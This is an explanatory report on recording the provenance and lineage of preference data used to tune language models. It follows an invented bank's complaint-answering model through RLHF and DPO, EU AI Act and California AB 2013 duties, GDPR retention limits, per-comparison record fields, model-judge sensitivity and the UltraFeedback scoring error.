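# Governing preference data in enterprise AI: provenance, lineage and reproducibility

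## Preference data, reward models and the meaning of lineage

Preference data are records of which of two answers to the same prompt somebody judged to be better. Developers use them to tune large language models for qualities such as tact and clarity, which cannot be checked against an answer key. Thousands of these judgments, often made by people on short contracts, partly shape the model's behaviour. Governing preference data means keeping records that trace a model back to these judgments and show who or what made them, under which instructions, and which training runs used them.

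### One complaint, from prompt to tuned model

The example throughout is an invented bank that tunes an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download) to answer customer complaints. Its preference dataset holds 20,000 comparisons. Thirty-five contracted annotators made 14,000 of them, 400 each. A model judge, which is a language model used in place of an annotator, made the other 6,000. The annotators worked under version 1 of the bank's written guidelines for the first 5,000 human comparisons and version 2 for the remaining 9,000.

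For example, a bank customer complains of being charged a £25 late fee on a card payment that the customer had sent on time. The complaint is the prompt, and the open-weight model writes two answers to it. Answer A apologises, explains that the payment cleared late because of a bank holiday, and offers to review the fee. Answer B only quotes the card terms. An annotator checks both answers against the guidelines and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice make up one comparison.

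The standard way to get from there to a tuned model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect comparisons and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The bank can skip the first step if the model it downloaded already follows instructions.

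A reward model is usually a language model as well, with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. What connects those numbers to the annotators' verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from a 1952 statistics paper. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a reward, the formula becomes the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

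P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = reward of A − reward of B

Suppose the reward model assigns a reward of 1.2 to answer A and 0.2 to answer B. The difference, d, is 1.0, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is therefore about 73%. Equal rewards would give 50%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73%, so a logged score of 1.2 can't be interpreted unless the log also identifies the reward model that produced it. The formula also assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that disagreement between annotators is noise around it. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert calls this a useful approximation, not a law of nature. The bank's annotators followed two versions of the guidelines, so some of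 what the formula treats as noise may come from the change in guidelines. Nobody can separate the two by inspecting the reward model's weights.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers to complaints and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed starting model, called the reference model. The result is the tuned model.

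### What other methods leave to record

RLHF involves many artifacts to track: the preference comparisons, a reward model with its own training run, a reference model, and all the answers that the language model generated and the reward model scored during tuning. Those answers are lost when the run ends unless somebody saves them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves less lineage to record. It trains the language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, according to *DPO*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The bank would need to record the pairs, the reference model and the settings of one run. Its reviewers would also have no standalone reward model to inspect or test on new answers.

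A model judge replaces the human annotator and can supply preference data for either RLHF or DPO. The record then needs the judge's exact version and the instructions it received, in place of an annotator and guidelines. Changing the judge can change the data considerably. The scores in *UltraFeedback*, a public preference dataset, came from OpenAI's GPT-4, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that they often disagreed with the judgements of a specialised reward model. Recording only that "a model judged these answers" is therefore not enough, although the finding doesn't settle which of the two was right.

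When a goal doesn't depend on opinion, such as a correct sum or code that passes its tests, a program can check it and training can use the result as the reward. The bank could use a program to check that a reply contains the case number and stays under 250 words, but not that it is tactful. The records should include the check's code, its version and the prompts it ran on. In AWS's hosted reinforcement tuning service, customers write their own code for objective tasks or give evaluation instructions to a model judge for subjective ones. A project may well use both, and then it needs both sets of records.

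### Why a comparison needs more context than an ordinary label

If a clerk tags the complaint above as "card fees", a second clerk can check the tag by reading the complaint. But nobody can check a comparison by reading only the winning answer, because the verdict also depends on other factors.

The lineage of a preference judgment includes the losing answer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison can be wrong. Answer A might misstate the reason for a delay and still beat answer B because of its tone. Anyone who later finds A in a file marked "preferred", without B beside it, could easily mistake it for an exemplary reply. The source of the answers matters too. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one,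 so a comparison between answers from last year's model may be worth much less this year.

A change in the guidelines can reverse a verdict. Suppose version 1 favoured short replies and version 2 favoured replies that explain the bank's reasoning. Two careful annotators could reach opposite verdicts on the same pair, each correct under their own version. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes such instructions as the specification that actually shapes the labels, and says labs normally keep them private. OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human feedback, in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert had to recover a copy.

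Annotators' preferences drift during and after labelling, and shift with the framing of the question and the design of the screen. Annotators may also favour answers that are longer or that flatter the user, without being instructed to. At the bank, one careless annotator accounts for 400 comparisons, or 2% of the dataset. The bank can find those comparisons in minutes if each one carries an annotator identifier, but will probably never find them otherwise.

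Many annotation screens ask how much better the chosen answer is, but that detail can be lost before training starts. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, quotes Anthropic's account of its 2022 work, in which the company kept only comparisons where the annotator expressed more than the weakest preference, left out ties, and weighted the rest equally. Sometimes nobody compares the two answers directly. Lambert writes that the pairs for *UltraFeedback* were made by matching the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. An accurate record of such a pair consists of the ratings and the pairing rule.

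Common file formats don't record the context of a preference. In OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for customers who tune its models, each line of the training file holds an input, a preferred output and a non-preferred output, with no field for the annotator, the guideline version or the strength of the preference. A bank that keeps only its training files loses that context, so it needs a second record, linked to each line by an identifier.

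### Provenance, lineage and reproducibility

Writers on data governance use "provenance" and "lineage" inconsistently. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat provenance as the wider term, covering origin, ownership, custody and rights as well as lineage, the record of what happened to the data. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, use provenance for origin and lineage for transformation over time, and consider it a mistake to use the words as synonyms. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, uses provenance to cover both. Its *PROV-Overview* (2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing.

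For preference data, it is more useful to give provenance and lineage separate meanings, because an organisation can easily have one without the other. Provenance is where an item came from, who or what made it, and under what terms. For the late-fee complaint, it includes who judged the complaint and whether the contract lets the bank train on that judgement. Lineage is the chain of steps that links source data to datasets, reward models and tuned models, including which tuned models the judgement went into.

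The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent computational results from the same input data, steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis, and reserves "replicability" for studies that collect new data. For the bank, retraining on the stored 20,000 comparisons would be reproduction, while having new annotators judge new complaints would be replication. How closely the retrained model must match the original is a separate question, because identical weights, similar scores and the same behavior on chosen tests are three different standards.

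Good records of one kind don't guarantee the others. The bank might retrain from a frozen copy of its files and get the same model without knowing who made any of the comparisons. A second training run might also produce different weights even if the bank knew the full history of every comparison.

Lineage is easiest to follow as a graph. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) offers a vocabulary for drawing one: entities (things, such as a dataset), activities (processes, such as a training run), agents (people, organisations or software with some responsibility) and plans (instructions that agents follow). Links run from later things to earlier ones. The bank's graph, starting at the tuned model and going backwards, looks like this:

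- The tuned model came from a tuning run. That run used the reward model, a set of complaints as prompts, and the open-weight model, both as starting point and as reference model.
- The reward model came from an earlier training run, which used a snapshot (a frozen, identifiable copy) of the preference dataset.
- The snapshot derives from 5,000 human comparisons under guidelines version 1, 9,000 human comparisons under version 2, and 6,000 comparisons by the model judge.
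- The human comparisons link to individual annotators, who acted on the bank's behalf, and to one version of the guidelines as the plan. Version 2 links back to version 1 as a revision of it.
- The judge's comparisons link to a particular version of the judge and to its instructions.
- Every comparison links to two answers, to the model version that wrote them, and to the customer's complaint.

The bank can also follow the same links in the other direction. If it discovers a mistake in version 1 of the guidelines, it can trace the 5,000 comparisons linked to that version (a quarter of the snapshot), then the reward model and the tuned model. The graph shows that the mistake could have reached the tuned model, but the bank would have to test the model to find out how much the mistake changed its answers.

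### Four positions an enterprise can be in

How much of such a graph an organisation can fill in depends on how it came by its model.

| Position | Records it can hold itself | Records that stay with others |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model | Data, comparisons, guidelines, reward models, training runs and weights for every stage | The history of any data or model judge from outside |
| Tunes an open-weight model | Comparisons with their context, the reward model, its own training runs, copies of the weights before and after tuning | How the original developer trained the model |
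| Uses a hosted tuning service | Uploaded comparisons with their context, chosen settings, job identifiers, test results | The provider's training code and hardware, any settings the provider picks, and often the weights |
| Buys a finished model | The contract, the supplier's documents, version names, its own tests and usage logs | All the preference data, reward models and training runs |

The bank tunes an open-weight model, and developers of such models seldom publish a full account of how they were trained. According to Lambert's chapter on preference data, as of 2026 no open model has fully open human preference data released with the methods used to collect it. The bank's graph can record the exact file the bank downloaded, but its information about anything earlier is limited to what the developer chose to publish.

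Hosted tuning looks convenient by comparison, and several large providers sell it. Microsoft (2026) offers DPO through its Foundry service, and Together AI's *Preference tuning* describes another version. However, hosted tuning can leave small, awkward gaps in the record. OpenAI's service has a setting called beta, between 0 and 2, that controls how closely the tuned model keeps to its earlier behaviour. The default, "auto", lets the platform choose the value, so a customer's record of the job may contain "auto" instead of the number used.

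A larger difficulty is that the service can end. OpenAI closed its self-serve tuning platform to organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to those that hadn't run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. Tuned models run only until OpenAI retires their base model, which for GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027. After that date, even a customer with complete lineage records for a tuned GPT-4.1 model will be unable to run, test or retrain it.

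A buyer of a finished model has the least information about its preference data. Lambert notes that outsiders can't check whether a commercial model reflects the instructions its annotators received, because the companies don't disclose that part of the process.

An organisation can be in more than one of these positions at once. If the bank rents its model judge from a commercial supplier, it is only a buyer for the 6,000 of its 20,000 comparisons that the judge made, however carefully it documents the other 14,000.

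## Establishing which records laws and standards require

Few of the records described so far are compulsory everywhere. An organisation's duties depend on its legal role, what it uses the model for, and where its customers and annotators live. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on documenting training data, but most of them do not apply to the bank.

### Role, place and use

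The Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is the product built around a model. The *Article 18* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as one that develops either, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. The bank builds its complaint tool and runs it under its own name, so it is both provider and deployer of the system. Whether it is also the provider of a model depends on a different test, covered below.

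The Act covers providers who put systems into service in the EU, wherever those providers are established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The bank charges its fees in pounds, and if all its customers were British, it could probably ignore the Act. We therefore assume from here on that it also has customers in Ireland and California.

The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. Most of these are uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Drafting replies about late fees isn't on the list, but letting the tool recommend credit limits for customers who complain could be. Less obviously, using the model judge to score the 35 annotators and drop the weakest could count as an employment use, even though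 no customer sees it. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), so the bank would be wise to record why it considers its tool to be outside the list.

### Which dates apply now

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Together with the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, it gives these dates:

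| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models new to the EU market |
| 27 July 2026 | The amended wording, including a rule on sensitive data used to detect bias |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties of providers whose models were already on the EU market on 2 August 2025 |
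| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as credit assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The 2027 date for older models comes from Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025). The postponement doesn't cover systems that deal directly with people, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. If customers chat with the bank's tool themselves, the bank must already tell them they are talking to an AI, but that duty doesn't concern training records.

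A high-risk system in service before its compliance date is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. The amendment doesn't specify whether another round of tuning on new preference comparisons counts as a significant change, so a bank that retunes every few months shouldn't rely on the exemption.

### Data duties for a high-risk system

If the bank extended its tool to credit limits, it would have to meet Article 10, on data governance, from December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 10* page refers throughout to "training, validation and testing data sets" and never mentions preferences or reward models.

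Comparisons almost certainly count as training data. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and DPO uses comparisons to do this directly. A provider using RLHF could argue that the comparisons fit only the reward model, which isn't part of the finished product, but that argument seems weak to make to a regulator because the reward model is used only to train the finished model on the annotators' judgments.

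Several parts of Article 10 fit preference data closely:

- The provider must have practices covering the origin of data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collecting it. The bank's customers wrote in to get a fee refunded, not to train a model.
- Annotation and labelling are on the list of data-preparation steps, which brings in the annotators' guidelines and the judge's instructions.
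- The provider must address its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Comparisons made under the bank's two guideline versions may measure different things.
- Checks for bias matter especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. That happens whenever annotators compare answers that an earlier tuned model wrote.

Article 10 also requires datasets to be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". This is hard to apply to comparisons, since two careful annotators can disagree without either being wrong. The most workable reading is that an error is a departure from the guidelines in force at the time. The bank can check for such errors only if it knows which version of the guidelines applied to each comparison.

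Article 11 also requires a technical file, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its contents. The file must describe how the provider used or modified pre-trained systems from third parties, and what the system is "designed to optimise for". For a system tuned with RLHF, an accurate description of what it optimises for has to cover the reward model. The file must also include datasheets covering the provenance, scope and main characteristics of the training data, how the provider obtained and selected it, and the labelling procedures. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible, but Annex IV doesn't require this for annotations. *TechOps* (2025) offers voluntary templates that providers can use as a starting point for the file, and smaller companies will be able to use a simplified official form.

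Suppliers hold part of this information. The 2026 amendment requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone supplying it with models, tools or services to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the supplier will give. For the bank, these suppliers plausibly include the annotation contractor and the company behind the model judge. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how a bank is meant to sign an agreement with a developer who only posted a model's weights online.

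Article 18 requires the provider to keep documents such as the technical file and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Banks keep the technical file among the records that financial-services law already requires. The ten-year requirement doesn't cover the datasets themselves. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities access to training datasets where they need it, but sets no period for keeping them. Providers and deployers must keep a high-risk system's operating logs for at least six months, but these cover what the system did in use, not how it was trained.

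### When tuning makes a company a model provider

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The bank's open-weight model is one of these, so the bank needs to know whether tuning the model makes the bank a provider in its own right.

A company that modifies someone else's model usually does not become a new provider. In its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) treats the company as one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

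The bank can check this with a rough calculation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). The assumptions are that the model has 8 billion parameters, its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, each comparison is 1,000 tokens long, and the bank goes through its dataset three times.

- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³.
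- The bank's tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 60 million tokens = about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The bank's computation is below the threshold by a factor of about 80,000. RLHF would take more computation, because the language model also has to generate answers and the reward model has to score them, but even a thousand times as much would reach only about 1% of the threshold. If the bank didn't know how much computation was used to train the original model and couldn't estimate it, the guidelines would set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model with systemic risk (broadly, one of the most capable). The bank's computation would still be far below either threshold.

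This test comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are its interpretation of the law and not the law itself, and the Commission expects it may change its approach as tuning grows more expensive. When a customer tunes a model through a hosted service, whether the customer or the original developer counts as modifying it may depend on who controls the weights. A company that keeps a model in-house may still be covered, because the Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others. Answering complaints could well qualify as such a process.

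A company that crossed the threshold would have to document only its modification. If it had tuned the model only on preference data, the documentation would be almost entirely about that data.

### What the developer of the base model must document

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models: a technical file for regulators, documentation for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two unless their model carries systemic risk. The bank may therefore have no right under Article 53 to any documentation of the model it downloaded.

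The bank should read the licence before assuming that an "open" model's developer is exempt from providing documentation. According to the European Commission, a licence doesn't qualify for the exemption if it bans commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. The developer of a model with such terms must still give the bank documentation.

*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out what providers must include in their technical files for regulators. The first part applies to every non-exempt provider and covers the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained, selected and curated them. Preference data fits this wording, but the text doesn't name it. The words "alignment and fine-tuning" appear only in the second part, which covers models with systemic risk, in a passage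 that requires providers to describe measures rather than datasets.

The clearest official reference to preference data is in a voluntary document, the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its transparency chapter, chaired by Oliver and Bommasani, comes with a *Model Documentation Form* for providers to fill in. A sample answer in the form describes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (ten passes through the data), so the drafters evidently expected providers to mention such data. However, the sample includes only one sentence about it, in an answer with a recommended length of 400 words for the whole training process.

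One field of the form covers how the provider obtained and selected its data, including the methods and resources used to annotate data and the models used to generate synthetic data. Only regulators receive that field, and only on request. Companies building on the model receive the broad categories of data provenance and a general description of curation, but not the annotation methods, the account of the training process or the number of data points. Even if the developer signed the code and completed every field, the bank wouldn't learn how the developer's annotators worked. The ODI's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* welcomes the detail on annotation and calls for more about the labour involved. Signatories keep earlier versions of the form for ten years, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*.

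The public summary is required even for open-source models. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that a company whose modification is large enough to make it a provider reports only the data used for that modification. The template therefore covers tuning data. Its categories are broad, such as user data, publicly available datasets, and synthetic data that the provider created. The judge's 6,000 comparisons would probably go under synthetic data, and the annotators' 14,000 might go under "data collected through other means".

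### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to the public in California to post a high-level summary of their training datasets online. A company also counts as a developer if it substantially modifies a system, which includes fine-tuning that materially changes the system's performance. The law has no computation threshold, so the bank could be exempt from the model-provider duties in Europe and still have to post a summary in California.

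The summary required by AB 2013 covers the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number of data points, the types of labels, whether the data contain personal information, when the developer collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data. The bank could meet this requirement with a page saying that it used about 20,000 comparisons of answers to customer complaints, some made by contractors and some by a model. If only the bank's own staff see the tool's drafts, it is doubtful whether the law applies, because it covers systems meant for members of the public. The law doesn't specify how long a developer must keep the underlying records.

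### Limits on keeping people's data

Data-protection law, by contrast, limits what organisations may keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart require them to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than their stated purpose requires. Neither sets a number of years, so the bank has to choose a retention period and be able to defend it. The AI Act leaves these rules in place.

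The complaints are harder to handle because removing a customer's name may not make them anonymous. A detailed account of a missed payment and a bereavement can identify the writer to anyone who knows them. The AI Act's ten-year rule doesn't justify keeping the complaints that long, because it covers documentation, which the bank can write without quoting a customer. The bank could store the original complaints separately with an early deletion date, and train on versions with the identifying details removed.

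An annotator identifier is also personal data as long as somebody can link it to a name. The bank has good reason to keep identifiers, because they let it find one careless annotator's 400 comparisons, but it rarely needs the names. The contractor can hold the list that matches identifiers to names and delete it once the period for pay disputes and quality checks has passed.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added, lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, for example to test whether the tuned model answers some groups of customers less helpfully. The organisation must record why no other data would do, must not pass the data to other parties, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The ban on passing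 data to others probably rules out sending it to outside annotators or a rented model judge. Because the data must be deleted, nobody can rerun the original bias test years later, so the bank should keep the test's design and results without the sensitive data. Requests to erase data that has already shaped a model, and orders to delete the model itself, raise separate problems.

### Voluntary standards

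ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, comes closer than most laws to requiring lineage. Its controls include a documented process for recording data provenance throughout the life of the data and of the system. An organisation can pay an outside body to certify that it follows the standard, but no law covered here requires it to. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality, including how to measure it and how to manage labelling. The German engineering association VDE recommends this series and ISO/IEC 8183, which covers the data life cycle, as practical guidance for Article 10, but both are also voluntary.

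The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests policies for documenting the origin and history of training data, and leaves the level of detail to the organisation.

A customer can make any of these standards binding by writing it into a contract. Under the AI Act, however, only harmonised standards (European standards listed in the EU's Official Journal) give a presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament, only one of the harmonised standards requested for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The others were still in development, including one on data that could add detail missing from Article 10.

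### Does any law require tracing a single comparison?

In Annex IV of the AI Act, the wording on data covers general descriptions and procedures. Some summaries of the Act suggest that it requires more. VDE, for instance, lists "versioning and traceability across the data lifecycle" among the things Annex IV requires providers to document. The annex does cover versions of the system and its software, but it contains no such phrase about data. None of the other laws covered here requires a record linking each comparison to its annotator, its guidelines and the models trained on it.

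The best argument for an implied duty is that the technical file has to demonstrate compliance and inspectors may examine the dataset behind it. If the bank's file described a single labelling procedure, it would be wrong, because the guidelines changed partway through. The bank could correct this by describing three batches: the human comparisons made under each of the two versions of the guidelines, and the judge's comparisons. The Act seems to require records at roughly the batch level.

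Data protection law deals more directly with individual records. Under the right of access, a customer or annotator can ask what personal data the bank holds about them, and to answer, the bank has to find the comparisons in which that person is identifiable. The right doesn't require the bank to trace those comparisons into a reward model or a tuned model.

The table sets out the bank's position as of December 2026. Bank supervisors' guidance on models adds expectations of its own.

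| Duty | Record | Holder | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and its British counterpart: binding now | Purposes and deletion dates for complaints and annotator identifiers | Bank; contractor holds the list of annotators' names | As long as the stated purpose requires; the bank sets the period |
| AI Act, Article 4a: binding now if the bank uses sensitive data to test for bias | Why the test needed that data | Bank | Sensitive data deleted once the bias is corrected, or earlier if its retention period ends |
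| AB 2013: binding now if the Californian public uses the tool | Online summary of the datasets | Bank | No period set |
| AI Act, Article 53: binding on the base model's developer, not on the bank | Public training summary; technical file unless exempt | Developer | Ten years for versions of the code's form, if the developer signed the code |
| AI Act, Articles 10, 11 and 18: binding from 2 December 2027, only if the use becomes high-risk | Description of the three batches, both guideline versions, the judge's version and instructions, signed test reports | Bank, with information from its suppliers by written agreement | Ten years after the system goes into service |
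| ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 5259 and NIST guidance: voluntary | Documented process for recording data provenance and quality | Bank | Set by the bank or by contract |
| Lineage of each comparison: no duty in the laws above | Annotator identifier, guideline version, both answers, and the runs that used them | Bank | Set by the bank, within data-protection limits |

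## Recording how each comparison was made

None of the laws covered above requires the bank to keep a record of each comparison, so the bank has to decide what such a record should contain. The training file needs only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Each extra field costs money or reduces privacy, so it should let somebody do something later that they couldn't do without it.

### One record, field by field

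Here is how the bank might fill in the record for the late-fee complaint. All the details are invented.

| Field | The bank's entry | What it lets someone do later |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Comparison 7,312, in the supplier's fourth weekly batch | Link the record to a line in the training file |
| Prompt and its source | Complaint about a £25 late fee, which arrived through the bank's web form on 6 May 2026 | Find the complaint if the customer asks about it, and keep it out of test sets |
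| Answers | Full text of A and B | Judge the pair again |
| Model and sampling settings | Open-weight model for both answers, with the file's checksum; temperature 0.8; limit of 300 tokens | Tell whether the answers came from a model close to the one in training |
| Display order | B on the left, A on the right | Test whether annotators favour one side |
| Verdict and strength | A slightly better | Leave out weak preferences or give them less weight |
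| Raw scores out of 5 | Accuracy: A 3, B 5. Tone: A 5, B 2 | Work out a new verdict under different priorities |
| Written rationale | "A is kinder and offers a review. Not sure the bank holiday explains the delay." | Check the verdict and the scores against the reasons |
| Annotator | Pseudonym P-17; two years in complaint handling (supplier checked references) | Find P-17's other 399 comparisons |
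| Guidelines | Version 2 | Separate a change of guidelines from a difference between people |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 10:42; took 95 seconds | Spot rushed work and drift over the weeks |
| Edits and filters | 13 May: bank removed the customer's name. 20 May: passed the duplicate filter | Reconstruct what the annotator saw and why the record stayed in |

Temperature controls how much the model's word choice varies between attempts. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

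From the verdict alone, the bank knows only that A won. The scores and rationale show that P-17 liked A's tone but doubted its facts. If the bank later decides that accuracy matters more, it can search for every comparison in which the less accurate answer won.

Annotators can record the strength of a preference with one click. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their first choices. They picked the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that many "slightly better" verdicts would change if people judged the pairs again. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

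They also removed 151 of their 972 main judgements (about 16%) because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks and other odd behaviour. Removing that much data is enough to change what a model learns. The bank should mark such records as excluded and give the reason, instead of deleting them.

The source of the prompt is easy to neglect. Argilla, an annotation software company, tuned a model called Notus on public preference data and learned only afterwards that some of the prompts came from TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. Notus's score on that test was therefore unreliable.

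### When a model is the judge

For the model judge's 6,000 comparisons, the bank should record the judge's exact version and the exact wording of the prompt, because rewording a prompt can change the judge's preferences even when the meaning stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges ten questions under two prompts that meant the same thing, with 20 trials each. The new wording changed which answer the judge preferred most often in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. That test was very small, but *JudgeSense* (2026) covered 25 judges and 880 items, and rewording reduced agreement on all four of its tasks. On two of them, the loss was large enough to matter in practice by the benchmark's own threshold.

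Display order also affects verdicts, so the bank should run each pair both ways and keep both results. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) showed three judges the same pairs in both orders, and they reversed their verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of items. The bank should also record the output format, which is easy to overlook but had a larger effect. When Jha asked one judge for a bare token instead of a small structured reply, and changed nothing else, it agreed with its earlier verdicts on only 47.2% of 500 items.

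Some judging tasks are much less sensitive to the choice of judge. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had three other judges re-annotate 2,400 answers to legal questions. Of the resulting pairs, 91.7% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed. The judges assessed fairly concrete qualities, such as correctness and completeness, and fixed rules converted their assessments into pairs. Tact is vaguer, so the bank shouldn't assume that another judge would agree with its own as often.

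Publishing a judge's prompt also lets others reuse it. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) scored new answers with the same prompt used years earlier to build the UltraFeedback dataset.

### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback also shows why written rationales are worth keeping. It has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 rated every answer on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, wrote a critique of it, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

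Other developers turned the scores into pairs by labeling the answer with the highest overall score "chosen", so a bad answer wrongly given a 10 would usually get that label. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that the open chatbot Zephyr-7B-beta was trained on these pairs.

In November 2023, Argilla's staff sorted the chosen answers by score and found that many at the top were poor. Some answers with scores of 10 had harshly negative critiques from GPT-4. In *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, team member dvsrepo (2023) reported that answers with scores of 1 or less had somehow ended up with high ones. After checking a few hundred by hand, dvsrepo concluded from the critiques that most answers with a 10 were useless.

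There were too many critiques to read, so a colleague ran them through a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive or negative. About 1,800 answers had a score of 10 and a clearly negative critique, and Argilla put the number of problem cases at about 2,000. The classifier also made mistakes, such as rating a complaint that the answer "provided no output" as positive with 99% confidence. Even so, among the 9,964 highest-scoring answers, the correlation between the score and the tone of the critique was −0.60, so higher scores tended to go with more negative critiques.

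Without waiting for a corrected dataset, Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the average of the four separate ratings, and the chosen answer changed in about half of them. The 2,000 bad scores could affect only about 3% of the prompts, so most of the changes must have come from replacing one scoring rule with another.

The error had only a modest effect on the finished model. Argilla trained Notus with Zephyr's recipe and changed only the preference data. Notus won 91.42% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 90.60% for Zephyr, and scored slightly lower on another test, MT-Bench (7.30 compared with 7.34). But these tests average over many kinds of question, and a bank would still want to know if its model had learned from 2,000 useless answers.

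The bank can make such errors easier to find by storing the judge's complete reply along with the score its software extracts from it. If a reply ends in "1" but the stored score is 10, the bank can find the error by comparing the two, without sentiment analysis.

### What one verdict leaves out

If a new scoring rule can change half the winners, users of the data can fairly ask what the original verdicts measured. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three automatic scorers. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's choice of winner on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. The third scorer, which judged only safety, agreed on 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

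The study's explanation is that the verdicts reflect one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, which the labels "chosen" and "rejected" don't reveal. That seems right, although the scorers are imperfect models, and even the general-purpose ones disagreed with about a quarter of the verdicts. A more cautious reading is that the verdicts give almost no information about which answer is safer. The stored ratings can't supply it either, because safety wasn't one of the four aspects rated. If the bank wants to know how well answers treat customers in financial difficulty, it has to ask for that score before the annotators start.

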